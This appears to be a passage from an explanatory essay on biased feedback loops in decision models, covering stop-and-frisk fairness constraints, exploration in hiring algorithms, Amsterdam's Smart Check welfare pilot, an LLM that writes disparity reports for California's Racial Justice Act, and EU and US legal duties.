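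Kallus and Zhou tested the idea on New York's stop-and-frisk records. They trained a model to predict whether someone stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon really had one. They imagined that police would use the model to choose whom to search, and constrained it to be fair among the people stopped. They then reweighted the records to match the city's population by race and precinct. The table gives the share of innocent people whom the model would target. "Equalised odds" is a stricter constraint that also equalises how often the model misses people with weapons.

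| Group | Equal opportunity: people stopped | Equal opportunity: city | Equalised odds: people stopped | Equalised odds: city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |

The city figures are rough because the model's inputs include officers' reasons for suspicion, which don't exist for people who were never stopped. Kallus and Zhou had to assume that, within each precinct and racial group, other residents would have looked the same on these inputs as the people police stopped. The figures therefore show what happens when the mix of precincts and races changes. They probably overstate how many ordinary residents the model would target, so the direction of the gap is more believable than its size.

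Reweighting can correct for a constraint like this if the institution has data on the people it left out. A lender may have this data if it kept the applications it refused, but police have no records of the people they did not stop. Even with the refused applications, a lender could not correct for the constraint in the example above, because it never approved anyone from the lower half of group B.

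### Interviewing people in order to learn about them

The lender could get the missing data by approving some of those people. Computer scientists call this exploration, and use exploitation to mean choosing whoever looks best on present evidence. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) built an algorithm that does both and tested it on 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only about 10% of interviews led to a hire.

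Li and colleagues first built an ordinary model that predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. Their second algorithm added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × distance from past interviewees

The distance is larger for applicants with features that are rare in the training data. With a single yes-or-no feature it is easy to calculate. If n past interviewees include a share q with the feature, an applicant who has it is at a distance of

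(1 − q) ÷ √(n × q × (1 − q))

With 1,000 past interviewees, 100 of whom have the feature, the bonus is 0.19 for an applicant who has it and 0.02 for one who doesn't. After the company interviews another 400 people with the feature, the bonus for applicants who have it falls to 0.07. So a group benefits from being unfamiliar only until the company has interviewed enough of its members. After that, selection depends on how those members did in their interviews.

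Li and colleagues trained both models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then used them to select from applications dated January 2018 to April 2019, updating the models after every 100 applicants. They also tested the exploring algorithm without data on race, ethnicity and gender, and the ordinary model with a quota that matched the applicant pool.

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Interviewees hired |
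|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |
| Exploring algorithm without demographic data | 14% | slightly below 27% (estimated) |
| Ordinary model with a quota | 19% | about 10% (estimated) |

About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic. The quota did badly partly because applications arrived continuously and the model had to choose about one Black or Hispanic applicant from each batch of 100, however strong or weak that batch was.

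The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the algorithms selected. Li and colleagues inferred those applicants' results from similar applicants who were interviewed. The estimates would be misleading if recruiters had noticed something about applicants that was not in the data. But the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and those chosen by strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters noticed little of use beyond what was in the data.

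Neither model appeared to learn much over these 16 months, and the ordinary one had a slightly higher hiring rate. Exploring showed its advantage in a simulation where Black applicants became steadily stronger during 2018. The exploring algorithm soon began to select more of them, while the ordinary model took much longer to do so because it selected so few for interviews.

Exploration fixes bias in the initial screening, but the algorithm still learns from the company's own hiring decisions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these decisions may reflect managers' biases, in which case the algorithm would learn to stop inviting the kinds of applicants those managers reject. The researchers had too little data on job performance to train a model on that instead.

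### Is it fair to experiment on applicants?

Exploration means treating some people partly as a source of information, usually without asking them. In hiring, this seems fairly mild. The person chosen gets an interview they would otherwise have missed, and the main harm is to whoever loses that interview, since the number of interviews is fixed. That person has less reason to complain if the old way of choosing was poor, as it was here. The company could also limit exploration to a small share of interviews and tell applicants about it.

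The same reasoning does not apply to every decision. A borrower who defaults on an exploratory loan is left with a debt and a damaged credit record. To explore in bail decisions, a court would have to release people it considers dangerous, and strangers would bear some of the risk. In fraud detection, exploring means investigating people with no evidence against them. An uncertainty bonus would be a particularly bad idea there, because it would subject unfamiliar groups to more investigations, just as it gives them more interviews in hiring. A benefit office that wants unbiased data could instead check a small random sample, which spreads the burden evenly, and write rules that limit the consequences of an honest mistake.

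### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud model

Amsterdam tried most of the standard technical remedies on one system. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications to pass to investigators. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit homes. They find nothing wrong in more than half of their investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher success rate.

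Amsterdam trained Smart Check, its welfare fraud algorithm, on about 3,400 earlier investigations. The algorithm used 15 features, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit claims, but not gender, nationality or age. The city then tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* breaks down the first version's results by citizenship.

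| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants fared about 30% worse than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality fared almost twice as badly as those with a Western one. On the measure in the last row, the model was harsher on Dutch citizens. The city also checked its caseworkers, which institutions rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

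To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality, much as in the example of the manager who hired fewer women. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants with real problems in their files and more weight to those without. The gap by nationality almost disappeared, but Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between parents and other applicants had grown, which the city had not checked for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had similarly warned that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular district.

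Between June and August 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others.

There were probably too many flags because the city had set the threshold too low. More than half the cases in the training data had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Nobody has explained the reversal, which meant that a correction that had worked on one set of applications failed on the next. Three months of applications is a small sample, especially when it is divided by group and only the errors are counted. The count of errors also depends on investigators' judgement of who deserved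 a flag, which the city admitted was open to interpretation.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, although some of the team wanted another year to improve the model. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the pilot, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

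A council of benefit recipients and advocates had asked the city in March 2022 to stop the experiment, arguing that affecting people's fundamental rights was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That objection would apply even to a perfectly fair model. But stopping did not remove the bias, because the work went back to the caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the reporters that this was also a decision in favour of a biased process. By the time of the Pulitzer Center report, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised study of its caseworkers' biases.

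Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says one can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. Amsterdam did catch the first bias in a harmless test, but it found the reversed bias only when it used the model on real applicants.

### Using the records as evidence

The records that make a model biased can also help prove past discrimination. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a defendant had to show intentional bias in his own case, so statistics about the whole system were not enough. Under California's Racial Justice Act of 2020, defendants in the state's courts can seek relief without proving intentional bias in their own case. They can rely on evidence that prosecutors in the county charged people of their race with more serious crimes, or that judges sentenced them more harshly,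 than people of other races in similar cases. A later law extended the act to old convictions.

A defendant first has to show a substantial likelihood of a violation. They can then ask prosecutors for data and try to prove the violation at a hearing, but few get as far as a hearing. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) cites a state committee that found only three cases in which a trial court had ruled on the merits of a statistical claim after a hearing. In two of them, the court rejected the expert's method and faulted the defence for not giving examples of people whom prosecutors had treated differently for similar conduct.

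Part of the problem is that public defenders can rarely afford statisticians. Komarla founded Redo.io, a free service that holds 95,000 California prison records. A lawyer chooses a county, a type of sentence and the groups to compare. Ordinary software calculates the disparity, and a language model, GPT-5-mini, turns the numbers into a report. Komarla did not let the model do the calculations, because language models had often got them wrong in earlier tests.

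The report has to explain measures that are easy to confuse, such as relative risk and the odds ratio. If 60% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants receive a certain sentence, the relative risk is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, but the odds ratio is (0.6 ÷ 0.4) ÷ (0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 2.25. A lawyer would be wrong to tell a court that Black defendants were "2.25 times as likely" as white defendants to receive the sentence. In one of Komarla's examples, comparing Mexican and white prisoners on property crimes, the odds ratio was 1.89, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.78 to 4.55, so the data were compatible with no disparity.

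Human evaluators with some training in statistics scored 30 of the reports from 0 to 1, and so did GPT-5-mini itself.

| What the report had to do | Human score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Blame the system rather than a group's inherent criminality | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Explain the limits of the data | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Explain statistical significance | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Reconcile different measures | 0.78 | 0.69 |
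| Explain what the sample size implies | 0.59–0.61 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Overall | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The weakest score matters most in court, because a prosecutor can easily challenge a small sample. The perfect score is less impressive because the model was prompted to attribute disparities to systemic factors. A judge might reasonably object that the report's explanation came from the prompt. Lawyers can change the reports before filing them, and Komarla says a lawyer needs to review them first.

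The prison records also have a form of selective labels, because they omit people who got probation, people convicted only of misdemeanours and people whom prosecutors never charged. If prosecutors dropped weak cases against white suspects but pursued them against Black suspects, a comparison of prisoners could miss the discrimination entirely. A court that grants a claim corrects one person's case, but the act does not require anyone to remove similar sentences from data that might later be used to train a model.

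### Which legal duties reach the loop

The EU AI Act is unusual in addressing feedback loops directly. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, and to take steps against those biases. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and the courts. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate the risk that biased outputs will feed back into the system, or reduce it as far as possible.

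The two articles leave some gaps. A vendor that sells a fixed model and replaces it every year may fall outside Article 15(4), although Article 10 would apply to the data for each new version. Neither article requires anyone to collect the missing outcomes of people the system rejected. They also do little about bias that people absorb from a chatbot and repeat in their own writing.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them through an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and is in force. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026), and other high-risk deadlines move to 2028. The amendment also makes it easier to test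 for bias. These tests often require sensitive data such as ethnicity, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the new rules widen the legal basis for using such data for this purpose.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where the law allows such decisions, people can generally contest them and demand a human review. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. But a successful challenge changes the result for one person, and the article doesn't require the company to correct its training data. If only a few people object, as in the Dutch redress scheme, most mistakes will go uncontested and the next model will learn from them.

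American discrimination law can reach further, because it lets a group challenge a tool's overall effect. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's applicant-screening software, which many employers use, rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disabilities. In 2024 a federal judge in California let him sue Workday itself, on the theory that it acts as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 or over nationwide. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. If the plaintiffs won, a court could order changes to a tool that serves many employers, which might interrupt a feedback loop. An award of money alone would not change the model or its training data.
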